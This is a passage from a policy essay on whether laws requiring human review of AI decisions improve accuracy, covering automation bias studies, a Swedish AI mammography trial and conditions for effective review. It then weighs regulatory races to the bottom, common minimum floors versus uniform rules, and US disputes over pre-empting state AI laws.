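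The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. One set of experiments in the pool shows both patterns. An AI identified 73 per cent of birds correctly and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90. On fake hotel reviews the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 55, and together they got 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

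Most of those experiments used older, narrower AI. The same team has since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, of which 171 also measured the AI alone.

| | Mostly older AI, 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
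| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

Stronger models have not changed the pattern. The gap appears to have widened from 0.23 to 0.35, but this may be chance because the ranges of uncertainty overlap and the two analyses share almost no studies. Explanations of the AI's output made no measurable difference in the first analysis, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Pairs that divided the work also did better than pairs in which both did the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, and their own checks of the pipeline's work were small.

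*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so doctors probably have even less room to improve on them.

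The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to justify human review on grounds of accuracy. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces the total number of errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × w. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all errors. If the system is wrong one time in five, review reduces errors as long as she makes fewer than one in eight of the correct outputs wrong. If the system is wrong one time in a hundred, that limit falls to about one in two hundred.

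This arithmetic weights all errors equally, as do the averages in the experiments. Lawmakers often care much more about some errors than others, and a reviewer who adds ten small mistakes may be worth having if she stops one wrongful arrest. Lawmakers can also limit the harm from reviewers' mistakes by allowing review in only one direction, as California does by requiring a clinician for refusals of treatment but not for approvals. A reviewer who wrongly reverses a refusal costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive anyone of care. Green's judges could override in both directions, and mostly did so to lock people up.

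### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

The benefit of required review depends on the reviewer catching a fair share of the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers that share. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists were shown a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was right for the first ten images, which gave them a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

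| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced readers did better, but even they got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The size of the drop may be different in a clinic, because real screening software errs much less often than this invented system and no patient depended on the answers. Other studies point in the same direction. In one that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it. Software can therefore mislead a reviewer by failing to mark a cancer, and an inspector who studies only the alerts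 that reviewers accepted would miss these cases.

Expertise may protect people better against automation bias on some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones.

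Training is the remedy that laws most often require. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a chatbot's advice. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the errors still misled doctors who had taken it. Older research that Green cites similarly found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The problem is not unique to AI, since the same wrong advice hurt doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers presented it as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

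The recruiters and bankers ignored good advice, and the radiologists followed bad advice. Lawmakers therefore can't write a rule that assumes reviewers everywhere tend to make the same mistake. Which mistake they tend to make depends on the task, how much they have come to trust the tool, and whether they can check its output against something else.

### One reader or two in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial measured what happens when a breast screening programme drops the second human reading for some mammograms. European programmes customarily have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial compared this with a system in which AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. It randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in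 January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez's review gives the figures for cancers found and for workload.

| | AI triage | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
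| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

Cancers found between screenings matter most here, because they include those that the readers missed. The trial is consistent with the pooled experiments, in which people with AI outperformed people without it. It does not show what the radiologists added to the software, because no group had its images read by AI alone. The division of labour, in which the AI selected which images got a second reader and the radiologists judged the images, may explain part of the success.

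A common rule requiring two human readers for every mammogram would have forbidden the new system. A 44 per cent cut in readings leaves a little over one reading per woman, so most women in the AI group had a single reader. A minimum floor would have forbidden this just as a uniform rule would, however good the results, because the floor could be exceeded only by adding something, such as a third reader or AI support for the existing two. Sweden would have had to persuade the other states to change the rule, and would have needed a research exemption to run the trial.

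A floor on outcomes, such as "no more missed cancers than with two readers", leaves the method open, but whether a system meets it depends on what counts as proof. In the trial, cancers between screenings were 12 per cent less frequent with AI. Allowing for chance, the true figure could lie between 35 per cent fewer and 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, so it passed narrowly, and it would have failed with a margin of 10 per cent. Proving no increase at all would have required a range about 2.3 times narrower. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of people, that would have taken more than five times as many women, over half a million, and even then the trial would have had only about an even chance of success.

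At worst, the 20 per cent margin allows about one additional missed cancer for every 2,800 women. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for saving nearly half the radiologists' reading time is a political question. If a lawmaker writes "no more missed cancers" without setting a margin, whoever designs the trial will decide that question.

A floor on missed cancers would also not account for overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer that surfaced afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later round, and some might never have harmed the woman, making their treatment unnecessary. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

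Once a programme has switched, its own figures are a poor way to detect a rise in cancers that appear between screenings. A region that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16 such cancers, and chance alone could easily move that number by eight in either direction. A rise of a fifth would add only about three. As with the small clinics in the earlier calculation, a regulator has to pool results from many regions and wait about two years for the cancers to appear.

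The sensible rule for a case like this is to keep two readers as the default and permit another method once a trial shows that it stays within a stated limit on missed cancers. New Zealand's building inspectors had to predict whether an alternative method would work, but Sweden had results from more than 100,000 women. Few other uses of AI will ever have evidence this good, and without it the law has to rely on the review itself.

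### What makes a review work

Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws say too little about the quality of human review. A reviewer can catch errors only if she is competent to judge the case, has the authority to overrule the software, has enough time, can see information beyond the software's answer, and finds out when she was wrong. An inspector can partly check each of these conditions.

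| Condition | What an inspector can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Qualifications, and scores on planted cases with known answers | Reviewers may recognise planted cases |
| Authority | A written power to overrule, protection from dismissal, and records of overrides | Managers may discourage overrides informally |
| Time | Caseloads and time stamps | A reviewer may leave the file open without reading it |
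| Information | Whether the reviewer had the original evidence and recorded a view before seeing the software's | The evidence itself may be wrong |
| Feedback | Whether the firm re-examines a sample of decisions and tells reviewers the result | Some errors, such as wrongly refused loans, stay hidden |

Authority on paper is the easiest of these to grant and seems to achieve the least alone. The American judges had full authority. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to reject any recommendation, but said afterwards that they would not challenge their employer's guidelines. Counting overrides is useful as a warning sign, because a reviewer who has never disagreed with the software in ten thousand cases may not be reading them. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because if the software is wrong once in a hundred cases, a perfect reviewer agrees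 with it 99 times. Some official guidance suggests that a decision counts as automated if the human nearly always agrees with the machine, which pushes reviewers to disagree with correct outputs.

The most promising step is to have reviewers reach a preliminary view before they see the algorithm's advice. Experiments that Green cites found that people used the advice better when they worked in this order. A law can require this, and an inspector can confirm it from the time stamps. The reviewer then does the whole job herself, so the software saves no time. That makes sense for a decision to remove a child from a family, but much less for sorting spam.

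Human review also works only where the reviewer has something to look at. Sánchez suggests that AI helped in mammography because a radiologist can inspect the marked area quickly, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The trials did not test this explanation, but it fits the other cases. A phone call can settle the courier's case, but a loan officer's review will probably add little unless the applicant can supply new facts.

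Feedback is the condition that firms neglect most easily, because no single case shows that it is missing. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have known these rates. Reviewers can also lose their skill. In examinations done without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before their centres adopted it, and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after. Sánchez warns that other changes over those months may explain the drop. If the finding holds, a rule that relies on human reviewers as a backup should require them to keep practising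 without the software.

Few small employers will meet all these conditions. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) notes that the expert group whose guidelines preceded the AI Act thought intensive testing could make up for weak human supervision. For a firm that hires forty people a year, relying on testing is probably the better choice. The provider can test a CV-ranking tool on thousands of applications and look for discrimination, which the firm's one recruiter will never detect. The recruiter can then concentrate on what she does know, for example that an applicant's employment gap was military service.

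### What error rates leave out

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses her income or her liberty is owed an explanation from someone who can answer questions, and a hearing at which she can say that her case is unusual. Green, although sceptical, accepts much of this. He cites philosophical work arguing that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement to be just in individual cases, and studies in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. Automated decisions also threaten due process when people receive no notice and cannot inspect or contest the reasons.

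The reply is strong, and the experiments do not refute it, because they measured something else, but it supports only a particular kind of review. Patients get no hearing or explanation from a doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds, or from a radiologist who silently provides the second reading of a mammogram. Most women would presumably give up the second reader for a better chance of detecting cancer, provided that a doctor still explained the result to them. Where review serves dignity, the law should therefore require the parts that the affected person experiences: notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a chance to add facts, and a reply from a named person with the power to change the result. The courier needs all of these, and they would also make the decision more accurate, because she alone knows that the restaurant sent her to its other branch.

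Accountability is harder to secure. Naming a reviewer gives the public somebody to hold responsible, but that person may have the least influence over the system, as the detectives in Detroit did. Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors may be blamed for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting right advice, so they have good reason to record why they followed or rejected it. Those notes would help a court judge the doctor fairly. To hold the hospital or the provider responsible as well, the law needs separate duties for whoever chose the software, set the caseload and decided what the reviewers would see.

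Holding hearings, giving reasons and spending enough time on each case costs much more than having a reviewer sign off on the decision, and a platform that pays for this has to compete with others that do the minimum.

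## Whether competition drags standards down to the minimum

Governments face a similar problem, because a country that makes platforms pay for careful reviews competes for investment with countries that don't, and may relax its rules to keep up. If many countries do this, protection falls everywhere. The risk of this race to the bottom is the best-known argument for a common minimum, and its strength depends on whether governments behave this way.

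### How a race would work

Suppose three neighbouring regions hope to attract warehouses where robots move goods and human supervisors can stop them. All three require one supervisor for every ten robots. One region cuts this to one for every twenty, and a retailer builds its next warehouse there to save on wages. The other two then make the same cut. No region has an advantage any more, so the retailer chooses between them as it would have before the cuts, but workers in all three now have half as many supervisors to stop the robots. Each region would prefer the old rule everywhere, but none can restore it alone without losing warehouses. A common minimum would let them restore it together.

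In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates made the classic case for leaving such choices to each region. He argued that when people in different places want different things, local governments serve them at least as well as a uniform national level of service would, provided that central provision is not cheaper and local choices do not affect outsiders. A region where a robot recently killed a worker may want more supervisors than its neighbours, and requiring the same number everywhere would suit some regions badly.

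In a 1992 article, *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*, the law professor Richard Revesz attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument itself. He compared states to sellers of the right to locate within their borders, with taxes and regulation as the price. People don't usually object when competition lowers the price of goods, and a state that accepts more pollution in return for jobs may likewise be giving its residents what they want. Revesz relied partly on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which competing jurisdictions choose the right standards. He also argued that a federal pollution standard would not stop states desperate for industry from competing for it, because they could cut taxes or worker protection instead. He accepted that federal rules make sense where pollution crosses state borders.

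Revesz's comparison works best when the people who bear the harm can put pressure on their government. Warehouse workers may be able to do so through a union. But job applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't know to vote against the politicians who allowed it, so a government could neglect them even without competitive pressure from abroad.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can raise standards. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that complied. They then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to welcome them, since strict limits shut out rivals with dirtier cars. Other states adopted California's limits, and Congress later tightened the national ones. Vogel called this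 the California effect. It depends on a large market, a rule about the product itself, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions.

It is unclear whether AI meets the last condition. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views of the EU's influence abroad, often called the Brussels effect. The first is that data protection rules spread because firms rebuilt their databases and consent systems once and then had no reason to keep a weaker set, whereas an AI provider can sell one trained model everywhere and write the full documentation only for European customers. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost more than following the code worldwide. Human oversight by deployers looks closer to the first view, because a platform can easily answer couriers in Lisbon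 within three days and leave couriers in Houston waiting for a month.

Businesses also differ in how hard they can press a government to lower its standards. Konisky's *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007) sets out three conditions, drawn from work by Harrison, for such pressure to work: the firm's threat to move must be credible, its departure must hurt, and giving in must not do politicians too much harm. A retailer can build its warehouse elsewhere, but a delivery platform needs couriers in Lisbon to serve Lisbon, so moving its head office does not free it from Portuguese rules on suspending them.

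A company can still threaten to leave a market over its rules. In 2016 Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, after voters kept a city rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers. They returned in 2017, when the Texas legislature replaced the city's rules with a statewide law that had no such requirement.

### A model with three regions

In a small model of the warehouse case, the three regions want 2, 5 and 8 supervisors per hundred robots. A region's loss is the square of the difference between the number it wants and the number it has, so being off by four is four times as bad as being off by two.

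Without competition or a common rule, each region has the standard it wants and the total loss is zero, which illustrates Oates's case. A uniform rule of 5 would cause a loss of 9 in each of the outer regions, or 18 in total, with no benefit.

Now suppose that competition makes each region choose two supervisors fewer than it wants, or four fewer, though never less than zero.

| Reduction from competition | Common rule | Supervisors per hundred robots | Loss in each region | Total loss |
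|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0, 3, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| 2 | Uniform rule of 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 0, 9 | 18 |
| 2 | Floor of 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 6 | 2.25, 2.25, 4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | None | 0, 1, 4 | 4, 16, 16 | 36 |
| 4 | Uniform rule of 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 0, 9 | 18 |
| 4 | Floor of 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 0, 9 | 18 |

Under the weaker competition, the floor of 3.5 leaves no region worse off than it would be without a rule. Even the most lenient region gains, because 3.5 is more supervisors than it wants but closer to its preferred number than the zero it reaches under competition. All three regions could therefore vote for this floor. The uniform rule does more harm than the competition, because it fixes the middle region's problem without regard to what the other two want.

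Under the stronger competition, a common rule halves the loss, and it no longer matters whether the rule is a floor or uniform. The strictest region could exceed the floor of 5 but doesn't, because without the floor competition would have driven it down to 4. The most lenient region is now worse off than it would be without a rule, so it would vote against the rule. If competition lowers staffing by d supervisors, a floor of 3.5 produces a total loss of 4.5 + d², which reaches 18 when d is about 3.7. Beyond that point the best floor is 5, and every region has exactly 5 supervisors.

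Revesz would say that the model assumes its conclusion, because it counts every reduction in oversight as a loss, even if the region's residents would rather have the warehouse. The model also holds the strength of competition fixed, but a floor probably weakens competition, because the strictest region has less to fear once its rivals cannot go below 3.5. The model may therefore understate what floors achieve. It also assumes that a region's choices harm nobody outside it, and it treats oversight as a single number, whereas real laws differ in kind as well as in strictness.

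The model's most important assumption is that differing rules cost firms nothing. A floor of 5 can then never do worse than a uniform rule of 5, because a region goes above the floor only to get closer to the standard it wants. Any case for uniformity therefore has to rest on something the model leaves out.

Suppose each additional level of supervision in use costs firms k, in the same units as the regions' losses, because they must redesign their warehouses and retrain their staff. Under the weaker competition, having no common rule leaves three different levels and adds 2k. The floor of 3.5 leaves two and adds k, and the uniform rule leaves one and adds nothing.

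| Cost of each extra level (k) | No common rule | Floor of 3.5 | Uniform rule of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 22 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 12 | 36 | 20.5 | 18 |

The uniform rule becomes the best choice once k exceeds 9.5, a high threshold because it is more than a region loses by having three supervisors too many or too few. If k were zero, a floor of 2 would do slightly better than 3.5, with a total loss of 8, but it leaves three different levels. The threshold is easier to reach with 27 states than with three regions, because there may be many more versions to support.

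Differences in the steps that rules require are a better argument for uniformity than differences in strictness. A robot maker that must fit a different stop control for each country has a strong case for one rule. The case is weak for an employer that must reply faster in one country than in another, because it can meet the shortest deadline everywhere, so differing deadlines never cost it more than following the strictest one. Firms can't do this when rules conflict, for example when one state requires reviewers to see the software's reasons first and another forbids it.

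### Settling on the floor

In the model, two of the three regions choose exactly the minimum under moderate competition, and all three do under strong competition. A race to the bottom should therefore leave many jurisdictions at the minimum. But finding them there is weak evidence of a race, because some governments would have gone no higher even without competition.

American environmental law offers evidence on this question because federal statutes often set a minimum that states may exceed. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *State vs. Federal Water Regulation in a Post-Sackett World* counts 24 states that allow rules stricter than the federal Clean Water Act, 14 that allow them with conditions, and 12 that prohibit them. The foundation, which campaigns against regulation, adds that many states with the power to go further have no comprehensive permit programmes of their own. However, a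 substantial number of states have gone beyond the federal minimum on clean air.

When a state forbids its regulators to exceed the federal minimum, the floor becomes close to a uniform rule in that state. In *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026), Woods compared states whose "no more stringent" laws differed in scope, strictness and duration. Industry's compliance costs were significantly lower in states with broader and more restrictive laws, so the laws seem to work as their supporters intend. However, compliance costs do not measure how much dirtier the air or water became, and states that pass such laws may have been growing more lenient anyway.

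These laws also remove a safeguard, because a state that may not exceed the federal minimum has to follow if the federal government lowers it. *Alabama echoes Trump with bid to limit regulatory science* (Aton and Waldman, 2026) reported in February that Alabama's legislature had passed a bill against pollution limits stricter than federal ones while President Trump was dismantling federal rules on greenhouse gases. Tennessee and Utah have also raised the threshold that regulators must meet before adopting certain protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Red States’ Sound Science Laws Echo Trump Regulatory Overhaul* (2026). None of this requires competition between states, since business groups can persuade a legislature to stay at the minimum whatever neighbouring states do.

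### The same law with fewer inspectors

A common rule sets what the law says, but seldom how many inspectors enforce it. A government barred from offering investors weaker laws can still offer weaker enforcement, which attracts less attention. Competition should therefore affect enforcement more than written law.

*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) tests whether countries weaken labour standards when others do. It uses an index of workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike, which covers 37 kinds of violation and scores laws and practices separately. In 148 countries between 1985 and 2002, both scores fell, and the score for practices fell faster. The paper then estimates how far each country's score moved with the average of the others, weighted towards larger economies. If every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score fell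 by about 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere lowered it by 3.8 per cent.

For practices alone, the corresponding figure was 3 per cent. For laws alone, the study found no reliable effect with these weights. With other weights, the effects for laws were smaller than those for practices. The effect of competition was much stronger among countries whose protection was already weak. Countries that had ratified international treaties on union rights tended to have better laws but worse practices, which fits the idea that some governments pass laws for appearances. The published article, *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (2013), covered 135 countries and reached similar conclusions.

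The result depends heavily on how the model treats changes over time. Davies and Vadlamannati assumed a steady worldwide trend, whereas researchers often give each year its own level to remove the effects of events that hit all countries at once. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, the link between countries became strongly negative. They argue that this method biases the estimate because each country is compared with an average that excludes its own score, so strict countries automatically face a lower average. The objection is fair, but it means the data can't easily distinguish a race to the bottom from a political shift that weakened unions in many countries at the same time.

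Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, objected that earlier studies counted improvements as well as deteriorations, although a race to the bottom would mean only that countries follow each other down. They matched countries by what they export and in what quantities, and kept only the years in which a country's competitors had become worse at protecting union rights in practice. One sample covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and another 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. In both, the effect of competitors was small and indistinguishable from zero, and in the second it was slightly negative.

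The two findings are compatible, because Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition between exporters. Still, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's result should lower confidence in a general race to the bottom.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill, in which competition keeps governments from raising standards, even if it doesn't lead them to lower any. Chill is hard to detect because the evidence would be laws that nobody passed. They reasoned that if chill exists, governments should raise standards when their competitors do, and they found no such pattern. For AI, chill is a more plausible worry than falling standards, because few governments have strict oversight rules to weaken. A race would mostly take the form of stalled bills and missed deadlines, such as those most EU states missed for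 platform work, though governments miss deadlines for many other reasons.

Research on written law gives even less support to the idea of a race to the bottom. *Environmental Policy Convergence*, a 2008 study by Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer, compared pairs of countries from a group of 24 industrialised countries, most of them European, between 1970 and 2000. It found that their environmental policies had become much more alike, mainly because of international harmonisation and governments' learning from each other. Competition for trade seemed to play no part. The study measured what the policies required, so it could not have detected a government that adopted strict limits and then stopped inspecting factories. *Regulatory Races*, a 2016 review by Bruce Carruthers and Naomi Lamoreaux of research on several kinds of regulation, reached the broadly similar view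 that competition doesn't reliably push standards down or up, and that much depends on how easily firms can move and how much the rules cost them.

In the United States, federal law sets many pollution standards and the states enforce them, so competition between states can appear in enforcement even where the written standards are the same. If states are racing to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its economic rivals should relax, and a state more lenient than its rivals should stay where it is. Woods found this pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules (*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, 2006). Fredriksson and Millimet, whose work Konisky summarises, found the reverse when they measured what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution. In their study, states responded to stricter rivals but not to more lenient ones.

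Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to their economic competitors, but they tightened enforcement as well as loosening it, so the evidence supported a race to the top as much as one to the bottom. Konisky's companion paper tested whether states more vulnerable to competition responded more strongly. States with small economies did, modestly, but slow growth, mobile industries and polluting industries made no clear difference.

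In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods later studied 35 years of enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and found robust evidence that states respond in the lopsided way that a race implies. In mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. According to FEE, an American foundation that promotes free markets, Revesz and the law professor Jonathan Adler said at a congressional hearing in 2014 that no empirical evidence showed any state behaving this way. Woods's mining study already made that claim doubtful, and the longer data make it hard to maintain, at least for enforcement in these two fields.

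Bank supervision provides cleaner evidence that enforcement can vary under one set of rules. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same bank and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. They traced the difference mainly to the weight state examiners gave the local economy, and partly to the state examiners' resources. They found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs in the industry.

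Together, these studies suggest that competition is unlikely to weaken written law, but that it is fairly plausible that it weakens enforcement, especially among jurisdictions that were already lax. If so, a floor for the oversight of AI would need to cover enforcement as well as the duties of firms. Otherwise, a state could copy the two-week review rule for couriers word for word and employ too few inspectors to enforce it. The EU has already had a long dispute over whether some national data protection authorities are too lenient with the technology companies they host.

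Some rules depend less on inspectors. A courier can tell when a two-week deadline has passed, and if she can sue, her government's budget matters less. She would find it much harder to sue over a vague duty such as "meaningful" review. A floor could also require each state to publish how many complaints its regulator received and resolved, which would at least make a lax regulator visible.

### Moving to a laxer sector

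Sectors can differ in strictness just as countries do. If the three regions in the model were instead three regulators within one country, a firm facing the strictest might redescribe its product to fall under a more lenient one, which costs much less than moving a warehouse. As products move to more lenient regulators, protection falls even if no regulator lowers its standards.

Financial firms have openly sought lighter oversight. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it under the supervision of the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency had a reputation for leniency and a financial reason to attract large firms, because it was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed and was sold within about a year, and Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. In Britain, "buy now, pay later" lenders grew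 for years outside the FCA's consumer credit rules, because the law exempted interest-free loans that customers repaid within twelve months.

Software is even easier to redescribe. The US Food and Drug Administration generally leaves low-risk products alone if they only promote a healthy lifestyle. An app marketed to reduce stress may therefore escape the medical device rules that would apply to an app running the same model but marketed to treat an anxiety disorder. A camera that detects drowsy lorry drivers could count as a vehicle safety device or as a tool for monitoring staff. A program that ranks job applicants could be sold as a search engine for CVs.

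It is hard to know how often firms relabel products to avoid a stricter regulator, because those that succeed don't appear in that regulator's records. Some device makers instead seek the stricter label, because hospitals and insurers often insist on approved devices. Lawmakers can reduce the reward for relabelling by applying a common minimum to all sectors, which narrows the gap between the strictest and the most lenient. They can also base the classification on what the software does to people. If a manager uses a drowsiness camera to decide whom to dismiss, the rules on managing workers should apply, however the camera is labelled.

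### The dispute over state AI laws in the United States

Americans debate floors and uniform rules as a question of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Some federal statutes override only weaker state laws. Under the privacy rules that implement the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), a state law that conflicts with the federal rules gives way unless it protects patients' privacy more strictly. Other statutes also override stricter state laws. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

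There is no general federal AI law that could serve as either. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that in August 2026 the United States had no comprehensive AI statute and that states supplied many of the binding rules. The most far-reaching proposal in Congress was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Unlike uniform harmonisation, a moratorium without federal rules prevents states from acting and puts nothing in place of their laws. In the warehouse model, it would hold all three regions at zero supervisors and produce a total loss of 93, far worse than the race. Real states would keep their general laws on discrimination and negligence, so the comparison overstates the harm.

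President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and excluded states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would give way where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. The objection is serious because pre-emption normally rests on a statute or on a regulation that Congress has authorised, and an executive order or a policy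 statement is neither.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and by Elon Musk's company xAI, the state replaced it with a weaker law built around notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto it. A threat from the federal government explains Colorado's retreat at least as well as competition from other states does.

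The trade group's case for one national rule is about the cost of differing laws, the k of the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars by 2035. About 561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a poor measure of cost, which depends on how many of them bind the same firm and whether it can satisfy them all by following the strictest.

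The leading bill in Congress has moved from a ceiling towards a floor. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They narrowed it after criticism. According to Trahan's office, the version they introduced in July pre-empted only rules on the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses, and left states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing.

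This version, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It requires risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and would bar states from adding new substantive duties on these subjects. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, called the result a "uniform national standard". On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

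By the end of November, Trahan had not published the full text, and no court had settled whether the administration could override state laws without Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

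A floor would also need a test for which state laws are more protective. HIPAA's rules require comparing individual provisions and define what counts as stricter, such as giving patients more access to their own records. Required numbers of supervisors per hundred robots are easy to compare, but many AI rules are not. One state might demand incident reports within a day but exempt smaller developers, while the federal rule allowed a week and exempted nobody. If courts compared one provision at a time, the shorter deadline could survive for large developers and the federal rule could cover the rest. If they compared whole laws, a judge would have to decide which one protects the public better.

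This bill does not cover most of the oversight that a courier, a borrower or a patient would notice. The July text preserves state rules for deployers and users of AI, so California could still require a clinician to make the final decision to refuse treatment. A state without such a rule could continue to leave the matter to insurers.

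## Labour law: minimum rights that states may exceed

The European Union has set minimum rights for workers since the 1970s. It did the same in the platform work directive of 2024, its first detailed rules on how software may manage people. Governments, employers and unions have litigated such minimums for decades, so there is plenty of case law on how far states may exceed them.

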